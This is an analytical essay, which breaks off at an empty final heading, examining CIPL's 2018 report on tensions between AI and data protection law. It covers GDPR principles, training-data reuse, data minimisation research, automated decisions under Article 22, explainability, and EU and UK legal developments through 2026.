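# The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's 2018 report "Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection in Tension"

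## Who wrote the report, and what it says

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL), a data policy think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, published *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection in Tension* in October 2018. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had begun to apply five months earlier. CIPL's main claim is that artificial intelligence, especially machine learning, is in tension with most of the principles behind data protection laws around the world.

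In machine learning, a program derives its own rules from examples, called training data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Developers want many examples, so they often use data that were collected for another purpose, and they cannot always tell in advance what the program will find. These practices are in tension with data protection law, under which an organisation should know what it wants personal data for before it collects them, collect no more than that purpose requires, and delete them afterwards.

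CIPL defers "specific responses and solutions" to a second report, *Hard Issues and Practical Solutions*, which it published in February 2020. Bojana Bellamy, CIPL's president, describes the first report in the foreword as a "level-setting backdrop" for that work. But CIPL's aims are already clear from the opening summary. It wants to remove "unnecessary roadblocks" to AI and to keep organisations from spending money on protecting data that pose no risk to anyone.

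### CIPL and its members

A group of companies and the law firm then called Hunton & Williams founded CIPL in 2001, according to CIPL's *Who We Are* page. Members pay for its work and the law firm subsidises it. CIPL had 66 member companies when the report came out, according to a footnote in comments it sent to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration on 31 October (CIPL, 2018). Membership was growing, from 56 the previous December (*Comments by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership*, 2017) to 90 in a later reissue of the report.

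That footnote gives a number but no names. A recent CIPL membership page lists members and project participants, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The page doesn't show who belonged in 2018, but Accenture, Google, Mastercard, Meta (then Facebook), Microsoft and Walt Disney are all on it, and CIPL illustrates the report with products or publications from each of them.

Bellamy writes in the foreword that people often describe CIPL as "a bridge among diverse constituencies", meaning chiefly business and regulators. On its website, CIPL presents itself as a partner of both and says its meetings with policymakers keep its members "engaged with key stakeholders". Both descriptions seem fair. CIPL does bring companies and regulators together, with funding from the companies and their law firm. Much of the report's legal description rests on statutes and regulators' own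 publications, which anyone can check. The funding matters more where CIPL moves from describing what the law requires to proposing a "reasonable" reading of it.

The report has no named author. The original text lists only Bellamy, as president and contact, and the reissue adds three more contacts, Markus Heyder, Nathalie Laneret and Sam Grogan. CIPL developed the paper "with CIPL members", according to its project page, and a project committee reviewed a draft in Washington in March 2018. The best clue to who drafted it is *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection*, an article by Fred Cate, a law professor and CIPL adviser, and Rachel Dockery, his colleague at Indiana University. In a footnote, they disclose that they excerpted portions of the article from CIPL's paper, and they thank CIPL's members and staff for their "generous support". Whole paragraphs are nearly identical in the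 two texts, which suggests but does not prove that Cate or Dockery helped to write the report.

Cate and Dockery conclude that data protection law is outdated and needs reform, and they propose five changes, starting with a shift from individual consent to "data stewardship". CIPL's conclusions in the report are more cautious. It writes that companies "can and must strive to comply" with existing law, that regulators should interpret that law reasonably, and that drafting new laws will be an opportunity to consider other approaches.

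### The principles at stake

The data protection law CIPL discusses goes back to 1980, when the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, adopted privacy guidelines with eight principles. Most national data protection laws include requirements derived from these principles. The GDPR makes them binding on every controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data.

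| OECD principle | What it requires | Closest match in the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation | Collect data lawfully, fairly and within limits | Lawfulness and fairness; data minimisation |
| Data quality | Keep data relevant, accurate and up to date | Accuracy; data minimisation |
| Purpose specification | State the purpose by the time of collection | Purpose limitation |
| Use limitation | Use the data only for that purpose or a compatible one | Purpose limitation |
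| Security safeguards | Protect data against loss and unauthorised access | Integrity and confidentiality |
| Openness | Be open about practices and policies | Transparency |
| Individual participation | Let people see their data and challenge them | Rights of access, correction and erasure |
| Accountability | Answer for compliance with the other principles | Accountability |

Data minimisation means that personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. CIPL considers it implicit in the OECD text and explicit in the GDPR. Under the GDPR's separate principle of storage limitation, a controller may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires, with exceptions for archives, research and statistics.

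CIPL finds tension nearly everywhere in this table. Only security and accountability have no discussion of their own. CIPL also calls its preferred remedy "accountability", as in the title of the whole project, *Delivering Sustainable AI Accountability in Practice*.

Besides following the principles, a controller needs a lawful ground for each use of personal data. The GDPR offers six:

- the person's consent
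- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- the legitimate interest of the controller or a third party, unless the interests or rights of the person concerned override it

CIPL points out that all of them depend on the organisation knowing why it collects the data and how it will use the data. Consent is the clearest example. It must be "specific, informed and unambiguous", but a company that does not yet know what a model will do with people's data will have trouble informing them. CIPL adds that asking each person for fresh consent for every new use could slow or block useful work.

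### Which data count as personal

These duties apply only to personal data, which the GDPR defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Someone can be identifiable indirectly, through location data, an online identifier or a combination of physical, genetic, economic or social traits. Other countries define personal data about as broadly. CIPL cites South Korea, whose statute includes information that identifies a person only when combined with other information.

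CIPL argues that AI blurs the line between personal and anonymous data in two ways. First, AI increases the demand for data and widens the range of what organisations collect, for example through sensors in phones and cars. Second, it makes data easier to combine, so that details that mean little on their own, such as measurements of a face or a way of walking, can together identify one person. As the amount of data in the world grows, any one data set becomes harder to anonymise. A data set that is anonymous when a company acquires it may therefore become personal a few years later, even if its contents have not changed.

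The report then gives examples of AI systems that use personal data but don't need to identify anyone. A car's sensors may record enough to identify a pedestrian, but the car only needs to detect the pedestrian's presence to avoid a collision. Similarly, developers who train a system to predict heart attacks in women over 50 need health records but not names. CIPL concludes from such cases that regulators should clarify the scope of the law, so that AI is not subject to "unnecessary regulatory requirements".

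CIPL does not acknowledge that these two lines of thought lead to opposite conclusions about how much data the law covers. If AI makes it easier to identify people from scattered traces, more data fall under the law, and for good reason. The pedestrian example suggests a narrower scope, but the GDPR's test is whether someone can identify the person, whatever the controller intends. Footage that shows a recognisable face is personal data even if nobody at the car company ever looks at it. Article 11 of the GDPR, which CIPL never mentions, covers controllers that have no need to know who people are. It frees them from having to gather extra information about someone merely to comply with the regulation. The pedestrian example is a better argument for lighter duties when a controller has no interest in identity than for treating the data as outside the law.

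EU law still treats data as personal if someone can be identified from it by means reasonably likely to be used. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that data under a code instead of a name can be personal for one holder and not for another. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR two months later, but White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition of personal data and add wording on coded data. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next.

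### From the tour of AI to the six observations

The legal argument fills less than half of the report. CIPL first explains what AI is, describes machine learning and its main applications (computer vision, language processing, robotics), and surveys the sectors that use them: health, transport, finance, marketing, agriculture, education, cybersecurity and public services. The examples include a Toyota robot that shoots basketballs, an IBM system that waters vineyards and, for data protection itself, a program that turns privacy policies into flow charts. Nearly all the examples are success stories, and many come from press articles or the companies' own announcements. The chapter on the law relies more on data protection authorities, particularly Norway's. CIPL presents no data of its own and cites no court decision.

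The report closes with six observations:

1. AI covers many technologies with very different stakes, so lawmakers and regulators have to look at particular uses; a blunder at chess is trivial and one in surgery may not be.
2. People already use AI every day, and it has great economic and social value.
3. AI needs large amounts of data to work at its best, and more data are nearly always better than less.
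4. Developers need data, including sensitive data such as ethnic origin, to find bias in their systems and correct it.
5. Human oversight will have to change as AI becomes faster and more accurate, because human intervention may at times be "counterproductive".
6. AI challenges some requirements of data protection law, which companies must still obey, while regulators should read them reasonably and lawmakers may look for better approaches.

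The list favours access to data. At the start of the legal chapter, CIPL sets discrimination and competition law aside as subjects for other bodies of law, yet in the third and fourth observations it uses the dangers of bias and monopoly as reasons to let developers have more data. The third is also in some tension with CIPL's own introduction, which mentions AlphaGo Zero, the Google program that taught itself the board game Go with minimal training data. The fifth is the boldest, and CIPL cites nothing to support it. The first, in which CIPL warns against generalities about "AI", is the easiest to accept, but it slightly weakens the rest of the list, because the claim that "AI" needs more data is such a generality.

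### Two texts, two dates

There are two versions of the report. The original is a plain document dated 10 October 2018 on its cover. CIPL's website gives the date as 29 October, both on the report's page and in the project timeline. The earlier date is safer to cite because CIPL used it in its 31 October comments to the US government.

The reissue, which CIPL now offers on its website, still has "October 2018" on the cover and a 2018 copyright notice, but someone at CIPL must have edited the text in March 2020 or later. It contains a link to the second report, dated 27 February 2020. It also gives a different year for the Tokyo Olympics, where the International Gymnastics Federation planned to use computer vision. The original has "Tokyo Olympics of 2020", while the reissue has 2021, and the organisers did not postpone the Games until March 2020.

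The two versions do not differ in substance, and the legal chapter and the six observations have the same wording in both, so a reader can use either for the legal argument. The reissue adds a table of contents, more subheadings and large quotations in the margins. Some of these give extra prominence to the complaints about the law, such as the claim that denying developers access to data "necessarily weakens AI". The figure of 90 member companies appears on a cover marked 2018 but dates from 2020 or later, so using it for 2018 would overstate CIPL's membership by more than a third.

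## Using personal data to train AI

CIPL bases its argument about training data on the observation that developers often cannot tell in advance what a machine-learning system will find. Besides complicating consent, CIPL argues, this means that a company can hardly keep to a purpose that is still undecided, and nobody can say which data are necessary or when to delete them. CIPL adds that deleting data on time would deprive society of whatever later systems could have learned from them.

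The observation is true, but CIPL conflates the patterns a system will find with the system's purpose. Developers rarely know the patterns in advance, but they usually know the purpose, which is what the GDPR requires them to state. A team that trains a program to detect tumours cannot say which features of a scan the program will use, but it can say that the program is for detecting tumours. Many of the systems in CIPL's survey, such as fraud detection and retina scanning, have a similarly clear purpose. The argument is stronger for companies that search old data for anything useful, and for today's general-purpose language models, whose developers could not list all the uses.

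### The remedies of 2020

In *Hard Issues and Practical Solutions* (2020), CIPL wants regulators to treat AI training as a separate purpose and to deem it compatible with the purpose for which the controller first collected the data. CIPL holds that a company may not simply give "use for AI" as its purpose, because that is too vague to inform people. It reasons that a system in training makes no decisions about individuals, so reusing their data for training does them little or no harm. It suggests legitimate interest rather than consent as the lawful ground.

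CIPL proposes a looser data minimisation standard for training, when developers need the most data, and a tighter one for deployment. Controllers would also write down why they need the data and what they expect to learn from them. Technical tools could reduce the risk further, such as synthetic data, which a program generates, and federated learning, in which devices train a shared model without handing over their raw data. CIPL concedes that these tools are immature and often too expensive for smaller organisations.

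Documentation is the least controversial remedy. The UK Information Commissioner's Office had asked for much the same in *Big Data, Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning and Data Protection* (2017). CIPL's first report cites that paper, but on a different point.

The compatibility remedy is the boldest. Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors for deciding whether a new use of data is compatible with the original one, and the consequences for the people concerned are only one of them. CIPL makes this factor nearly the whole test, so that a use becomes less compatible as its risk rises. It also suggests that purpose limitation would work better if it relied less on the original terms of collection. Those terms are what the principle protects, so CIPL is replacing the principle more than interpreting it. A special rule for training also fits badly with CIPL's advice, later in the report,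 that solutions should be technology-neutral.

### Old hospital scans

CIPL mentions old medical scans as data in which new software might find new value. Suppose a hospital took chest scans to treat patients and now wants to use them to train a model that detects lung tumours. The table applies the five factors to this case under a narrow reading and under the reading that CIPL's general argument implies.

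| Factor | Narrow reading | CIPL's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Treating one patient and building a tool for others are different aims | Training can coexist with the original care and does not undermine it |
| Context of collection | Patients gave the scans to their doctors in confidence | The original terms matter less than the risk of the new use |
| Nature of the data | Health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly | Sensitive data call for more controls |
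| Consequences | A leak could reveal a diagnosis | The model decides nothing about these patients |
| Safeguards | Removing names may not make a scan anonymous | Coded data, access limits and a risk assessment weigh heavily |
| Likely result | Incompatible without fresh consent or a specific law | Compatible |

One case suggests that regulators take the context seriously. In 2017 the UK Information Commissioner found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken data protection law when it gave Google's DeepMind the records of 1.6 million patients to test an app for detecting kidney injury. The patients would not reasonably have expected this use of their records. The app did not use AI and the case fell under older UK law, but the hospital was using the records to test a product before relying on it for care, which CIPL considers low in risk.

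The hospital may have a better option than CIPL's remedies. The GDPR already presumes that further use for scientific research is compatible with the original purpose, provided that the researchers apply safeguards. But to use health data, the hospital also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, such as explicit consent or a research law. Legitimate interest is not one of them, and a public hospital cannot rely on it for its public tasks. CIPL's remedies would therefore not be enough in its own example.

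### How risky is training?

CIPL's premise that training does little harm is right about harms such as losing a loan or a job, which adjusting a model's parameters does not cause. But a model can also memorise its training data and reveal them later.

Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. The model eventually stopped and sometimes produced passages from its training data instead. The researchers spent about $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages word for word. About 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as names and contact information.

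A tumour detector produces a score and no text, so it cannot leak in this way, but it can still reveal whose data it was trained on. Shokri, Stronati, Song and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. A model tends to be more confident about examples it was trained on. The researchers trained imitation models on data they controlled to learn what that extra confidence looks like, then used it to tell whether a given record had been in the target model's training set. One of their data sets held hospital discharge records. If a model was trained only on cancer patients' records, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training set also learns that the person had cancer.

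Developers can limit both risks with differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single record can change the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. The noise usually reduces accuracy somewhat. CIPL's premise therefore holds for some training but not all, depending on the model, the data and the safeguards. This is a reason to assess each case rather than deem all training compatible.

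### Is more data better than less?

CIPL writes that "more data is better than less, and there is almost never enough". Research on language models supports the first half. Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as the amount of data D grows, roughly in proportion to D^−0.095 when the model is large enough. The returns diminish quickly, since doubling the data reduces the error by only about 6% (2^−0.095 ≈ 0.94) and a tenfold increase reduces it by about 20%. These results don't establish whether the last million records are "necessary", which is the test under data minimisation.

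The two regulators CIPL quotes for support made more limited points. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy* (2018) that most AI applications need "huge volumes of data", but it also treated minimisation as a matter of proportionality, which developers can respect by making individuals harder to identify. The UK regulator referred to analysing "all of the data that is available" to explain how big data differs from older statistics based on samples, not to endorse the practice. Elsewhere it warns that finding a useful correlation does not retroactively justify obtaining the data.

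CIPL's own counterexample is AlphaGo Zero, which it credits with learning Go from "minimal training data". The program needed plenty of data, though none of it was about people. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser, Simonyan and colleagues, 2017) reports that it used no human games but played 4.9 million against itself in three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. This worked because the rules of Go let a computer generate perfect practice games. No such rules exist for lung disease, so the example offers little help to a hospital.

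In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Tran, Shokri and colleagues (2024) turn the legal principle of data minimisation into an optimisation problem, in which a developer deletes as many entries from a data set as possible while ensuring that a model trained on the rest does at most α worse than one trained on everything. The deletions can differ from person to person. When the researchers attacked the reduced data, they found that privacy had often improved less than the amount of deleted data would suggest, because what remained could still identify people or allow an attacker to reconstruct the missing entries. Deleting data therefore protects privacy less than lawmakers assume, unless the developer chooses the deletions with those attacks in mind.

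*Learning to Limit Data Collection via Scaling Laws* (Shanmugam, Diaz, Shabanian and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that fits a curve to a model's performance as data arrive, predicts the gain from collecting more, and stops when that gain falls below a threshold. This answers CIPL's complaint that nobody can know beforehand what data is necessary, because a developer can find out during collection. Someone still has to choose the threshold, which is as much a legal judgement as a technical one.

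The earliest of these experiments, reported in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (Biega, Potash, Daumé and colleagues, 2020), tested two standard recommendation algorithms on film ratings and location data. It gave the algorithms only part of each user's history and compared several ways of choosing that part. Average quality did not necessarily fall by much, but recommendations worsened far more for some users than for others. *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (Finck and Biega, 2021) concludes that such systems could use much less data than they do. CIPL's claim therefore looks too strong for recommender systems, which many of its members run. It is most plausible for the largest language models, which none of this work covered.

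### Sensitive data and bias

CIPL argues more convincingly that developers sometimes need sensitive data to find bias. Removing ethnicity from a data set does not remove discrimination, because a system can pick up the same pattern from other variables.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two ethnic groups. Its system refuses everyone in one postcode, where 80% of the first group and 20% of the second live. It therefore refuses 400 people from the first group and 100 from the second, even though it has no data on ethnicity. An auditor without group labels sees only that the lender refused 500 of the 1,000 applicants.

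The auditor does not need everyone's label, though. Suppose the auditor asks applicants at random until 50 from each group have answered. About 40 of the first 50 and 10 of the second will have been refused. This gap of 60 percentage points is more than seven times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Detecting a smaller gap requires more people. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference around a refusal rate of 50%, the auditor would need roughly 1,600 from each group. Even then, the auditor could delete the labels after the test and draw a new sample the following year.

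CIPL goes further and calls it "absolutely necessary" for organisations to process and retain such data. Its facial recognition example supports processing the data better than it supports retaining it. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) labelled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament by skin type and used them to test three commercial systems that guess a person's gender. The highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. This small labelled set was enough to expose the problem. Microsoft, one of the companies tested, then gathered more varied training data to help correct it. Correcting bias may therefore take much more data than finding it, but neither task requires a company to keep everyone's sensitive data indefinitely.

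### Pneumonia and asthma

CIPL's other example is a study by Microsoft researchers in which pneumonia patients with asthma appeared less likely to die. CIPL suggests that these patients sought treatment earlier, and that the researchers could deal with the error more easily because they had left asthma in the model.

The original study, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* by Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues (2015), gives a different account. In the 1990s, an earlier project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The doctors knew that hospitals sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective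 that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent them home without the care that was saving them. The researchers rejected the neural network because nobody could tell what other rules like this it had learned.

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with data on 14,199 patients. Their model adds up a separate effect for each variable and for some pairs of variables, and doctors can look at each effect as a graph. The asthma effect appeared again, but this time an expert could see and remove it.

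The problem was visible in the intelligible models but not in the neural network, which also had the asthma variable. CIPL is right that keeping the variable was still useful, because a model without it could have learned the same pattern from other signs of lung disease, where nobody would have thought to look. But the example is about hospital care distorting the data, not about discrimination, and it supports using intelligible models at least as well as it supports access to sensitive data.

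### The law at the end of 2026

EU law has since moved towards several of CIPL's remedies, though usually with conditions that CIPL did not propose. In Opinion 28/2024 (December 2024), the European Data Protection Board accepted that developers can rely on legitimate interest to train AI models if they show that the interest is lawful, that they need the personal data to pursue it, and that people's rights do not override it. The Board did not accept that training is harmless, and it considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. Using a model that was trained unlawfully may also be unlawful. The opinion does not cover compatible purposes or sensitive data, so it does not address CIPL's boldest remedy.

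Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. Providers must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass it on, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission beyond high-risk systems as part of a package of AI Act amendments. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, approved the final version of the package in June 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the new regulation postpones the obligations for high-risk systems.

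The Commission's proposed changes to the GDPR, in a second part of the Digital Omnibus, are still under negotiation. According to the law firm Noerr's *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, a new Article 88c would expressly allow companies to base AI training on legitimate interest, unless people's interests override it. *Digital Regulation*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, also describes a new permission to use sensitive data in developing and operating AI.

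The EU's data protection authorities supported Article 88c in February 2026 on condition that lawmakers added safeguards, according to Agence Europe (2026). A Council draft of 15 April removed the article, and Agence Europe reported the change under the headline *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October, the member states had reversed this. Their position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), allows training on the ground of legitimate interest and includes a right to object, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). White adds that it contains safeguards for training on sensitive data.

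Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia had objected, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. Spain wanted to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data, while the other three complained that a special rule for AI would break with the GDPR's technology-neutral approach. CIPL had recommended that technology-neutral approach in 2020.

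Critics consider the safeguards empty. The privacy campaign group noyb argues in *AI*, a statement of 23 October, that the Council's text would make AI companies' interests prevail almost automatically, and that the right to object it mentions already exists. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls that right largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data, because developers have no obvious way to remove one person's contribution. A patient's objection would therefore come too late if the tumour detector had already been trained on their scan.

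The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree on fundamental points. Stroebele Romero quotes the Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand as rejecting any compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants "a real deregulation agenda". They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through.

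## Automated decisions and the duty to explain them

CIPL's case for looser rules on training depends on the point that training a model involves no decisions about individuals. Once a company deploys the model, it may use it to make such decisions. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

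There are three exceptions. A company may leave such a decision to a machine if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human review, give their point of view and contest the decision. If the decision uses sensitive data, the company also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

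A decision covered by Article 22 remains covered if an employee approves whatever the system recommends. The Article 29 Working Party (WP29), the body of EU data protection authorities that issued joint guidance until May 2018, required meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

### A ban or a right?

Article 22 is worded as a right, but its list of exceptions would suit a ban. In draft guidelines of October 2017, the Working Party read it as a ban, under which companies may not make these decisions by machine unless an exception applies, even if no one objects. In its comments of 1 December 2017, CIPL argued that companies may make them until the person concerned invokes the right.

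CIPL pointed out that Article 22 is in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights and, like the articles around it, begins with what a person "shall have the right" to do. Where lawmakers wanted a ban, as for sensitive data, they wrote that processing "shall be prohibited". An earlier draft of the GDPR had allowed automated decisions "only if" certain conditions applied, but lawmakers dropped that wording. The GDPR also requires companies to help people exercise their rights under Articles 15 to 22, which CIPL thought made sense only if Article 22 contains a right.

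CIPL's other main argument was that a ban with three exceptions would prevent companies from relying on legitimate interest, the ground it considered suitable for screening job applicants, checking customers for money laundering and testing whether workers are fit to work in an industrial plant. Companies would have to ask for consent more often, and people would grow tired of giving it.

Some lawyers agreed. Meyer's *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?* quotes Eduardo Ustaran of the law firm Hogan Lovells, who feared that a ban would in effect outlaw automated price differences in online shops. Elle Todd of CMS, another law firm, noted that the UK regulator had described Article 22 as a right that people may exercise.

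The Working Party kept its reading of Article 22 as a prohibition in the final guidelines of February 2018 and defended it in an annex. The chapter on individual rights, which includes Article 22, also contains duties that companies must fulfil without being asked, such as the duty to inform people. When an exception allows an automated decision, the right that people can exercise is the right to human review. Above all, the consent exception would make little sense if Article 22 were a right to object, because nobody can both consent and object to the same decision. The GDPR's preamble also says that such decisions "should be allowed" in the three excepted cases, which implies that they are otherwise forbidden.

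The Working Party's argument was stronger. CIPL's points about wording and placement are reasonable, but under its reading the exceptions would have much less effect.

CIPL had more success on the question of which automated decisions the rules should cover. It wanted a high threshold and offered a table of examples, some of which appear here in pairs.

| Significant enough, according to CIPL | Usually not significant enough, according to CIPL |
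|---|---|
| Deciding who has access to banking or insurance | Rejecting a transaction because of a high fraud score |
| Promoting an employee or paying a bonus | Predicting which employees may leave and offering them incentives to stay |
| Deciding who has access to energy services, and at what tariff | Disconnecting a service when a customer pays late |
| Admitting a student to university | Showing people ordinary targeted advertising |

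The distinction is sometimes unclear, since a household whose electricity is disconnected could fall on both sides of the third row. But the Working Party's final guidelines required effects similar in weight to legal ones and no longer described the threshold as "more than trivial", a phrase CIPL had asked it to delete. The Working Party also dropped the example of a customer who loses phone service after forgetting to pay a bill before a holiday, though it still counted the cancellation of a contract as a legal effect.

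The first report restates the objection more mildly, without citing the 2017 comments or repeating the textual arguments. CIPL writes that the Working Party's interpretation limits the available legal grounds and "notably prevents the use of legitimate interest". It stresses that a clear threshold is crucial "to prevent stifling of AI innovation", and quotes the Working Party's assurance that Article 22 covers only decisions with a serious impact.

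### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €10,000. The bank's program gives her a score of 460, below the cut-off of 500, and rejects her application before anyone at the bank has seen it. Article 22 covers this decision under both readings, but with different effects.

| | Article 22 as a ban | Article 22 as a right |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank needs before it uses the program | One of the three exceptions | Any suitable lawful ground, including legitimate interest |
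| If the applicant does nothing | The refusal is unlawful unless an exception applies | The refusal stands |
| If she objects beforehand | The bank still needs an exception | The bank must stop unless an exception applies |
| If she objects afterwards | She gets human review under the contract or consent exception | She gets human review |

The bank would probably argue that the automated decision is necessary for entering into a contract. The Working Party accepted this argument for an employer with tens of thousands of job applications, but not where a less intrusive method would work just as well. A large online lender therefore has a better case than a small bank with a few applications a day.

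If the bank has a valid exception, the applicant gets almost the same result under both readings, so the dispute matters mainly when the bank has none. Under a ban, that bank has broken the law even if no applicant complains, and a regulator can step in. If Article 22 is only a right, the bank can keep making such decisions until someone invokes it. CIPL answered that companies would have to tell people about the right and how to use it, but many people do not read such notices.

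### What the courts and lawmakers decided

The EU's Court of Justice settled the matter in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and SCHUFA explained the method in outline but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions.

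The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might get no explanation, because the lender usually cannot explain the score and the agency would have no duty to. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, contrary to what CIPL had argued. The ruling makes Article 22 harder to avoid. If the bank in the example buys its scores and its staff nearly always follow them, the credit agency needs an exception too.

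In the Digital Omnibus, the European Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 to list when companies may make such decisions. The three exceptions would remain, and legitimate interest would still not be one of them. But a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The small bank would no longer have to show that its staff could not cope with the applications. The present Article 22 continues to apply until lawmakers adopt the change.

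The UK has gone much further towards CIPL's position. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with rules that have applied since February 2026. Companies may now make significant decisions by machine on most lawful grounds, including ordinary legitimate interest, though tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data. They must still inform people, let them respond and contest the decision, and offer human review. A lender in London can therefore rely on legitimate interest to automate refusals, which a lender in Frankfurt cannot do. The UK needed a new law to make this change, which suggests that the old text did not support CIPL's reading well.

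### The "black box"

People can't easily contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it, so the GDPR requires companies that make decisions under Article 22 to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved". CIPL argues in the first report that this can be difficult with complex AI. It cites the Norwegian data protection authority, which wrote that neural networks can make it "practically impossible" to explain how a system weighs information. It also quotes the law professor Paul Ohm, who asked how anyone can give notice of "the unpredictable and unexplainable". CIPL adds that opacity makes bias harder to detect and decisions harder to contest, but notes that companies are working on explainable AI.

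The technical problem is real, but the law does not require companies to solve it completely. Explaining how a whole model works is much harder than explaining why it refused one applicant. The Working Party asked for the main criteria behind a decision and said that companies need not disclose the full algorithm. CIPL welcomed this position in 2017 and argued that source code and long technical descriptions would only confuse people. The first report leaves out this distinction and so overstates the conflict with the law.

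The Court of Justice confirmed the distinction in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. Telling a person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough.

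Such an explanation is easy to give for the refused loan. Suppose every applicant starts with 560 points and loses 40 for each missed payment in the past two years and 20 for having moved house in the past year. The woman missed two payments and moved, so her score is 560 − 80 − 20 = 460. With only one missed payment, she would have scored 500 and received the loan. If she had missed both payments but not moved, she would have scored 480, which is still too low.

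The bank can find this out by changing one entry and running the program again, even if nobody can follow the program's internal calculations. The answer gives the applicant something to check, since one of the missed payments may be an error. But with a complex model, many different changes may alter the result, and the bank could choose to report the least embarrassing one. The Royal Society's *AI and interpretability policy briefing* warns that explanations can deceive people or help them game a system.

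CIPL had also wanted limits on disclosure to protect trade secrets. The Court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides by weighing the company's interests against the person's.

### CIPL's four boxes

In the second report, CIPL proposes to match disclosure to its audience. A regulator investigating a lender may need details of the model, its data and its tests for bias, which would overwhelm an applicant. A business that buys a system needs to know its accuracy and limits. How much to disclose would depend on the impact of a decision and on whether people can see that a machine is processing their data. CIPL illustrates this with a figure of four boxes, shown here with examples from the report.

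| | Visible processing | Invisible processing |
|---|---|---|
| **Impactful** | High need for transparency (applying for a loan) | Highest need (political marketing) |
| **Trivial** | Lowest need (film recommendations) | Low need |

The figure is a sensible way to set priorities, and few people need a detailed account of why a website suggested a film. But a company would have to decide which box its own system belongs in, and it has an incentive to rate the impact as trivial. Visibility is also a matter of degree. The loan applicant knows that she applied, but she may not know that a credit agency scored her or which data it used.

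When a company cannot explain a decision well enough, CIPL would rely on redress, a quick and visible way to have the decision changed. Its example is a machine that checks boarding passes and wrongly stops a passenger, who needs someone to open the gate more than an explanation of how the software works. CIPL also warns that review must not become a "rubber stamp".

Redress works well for mistakes that are obvious to everyone. A passenger can show a passport, but a loan applicant who does not know what counted against her does not know what evidence to bring. Redress can make up for a weak explanation only if the reviewer examines the whole case afresh. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), offers a more complete approach. It separates explanations of process, such as how a company tested its system for fairness, from explanations of the outcome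 in a particular case. A company can explain its process even if its model is opaque, but the guidance covers both kinds of explanation.

### What the citizens' juries found

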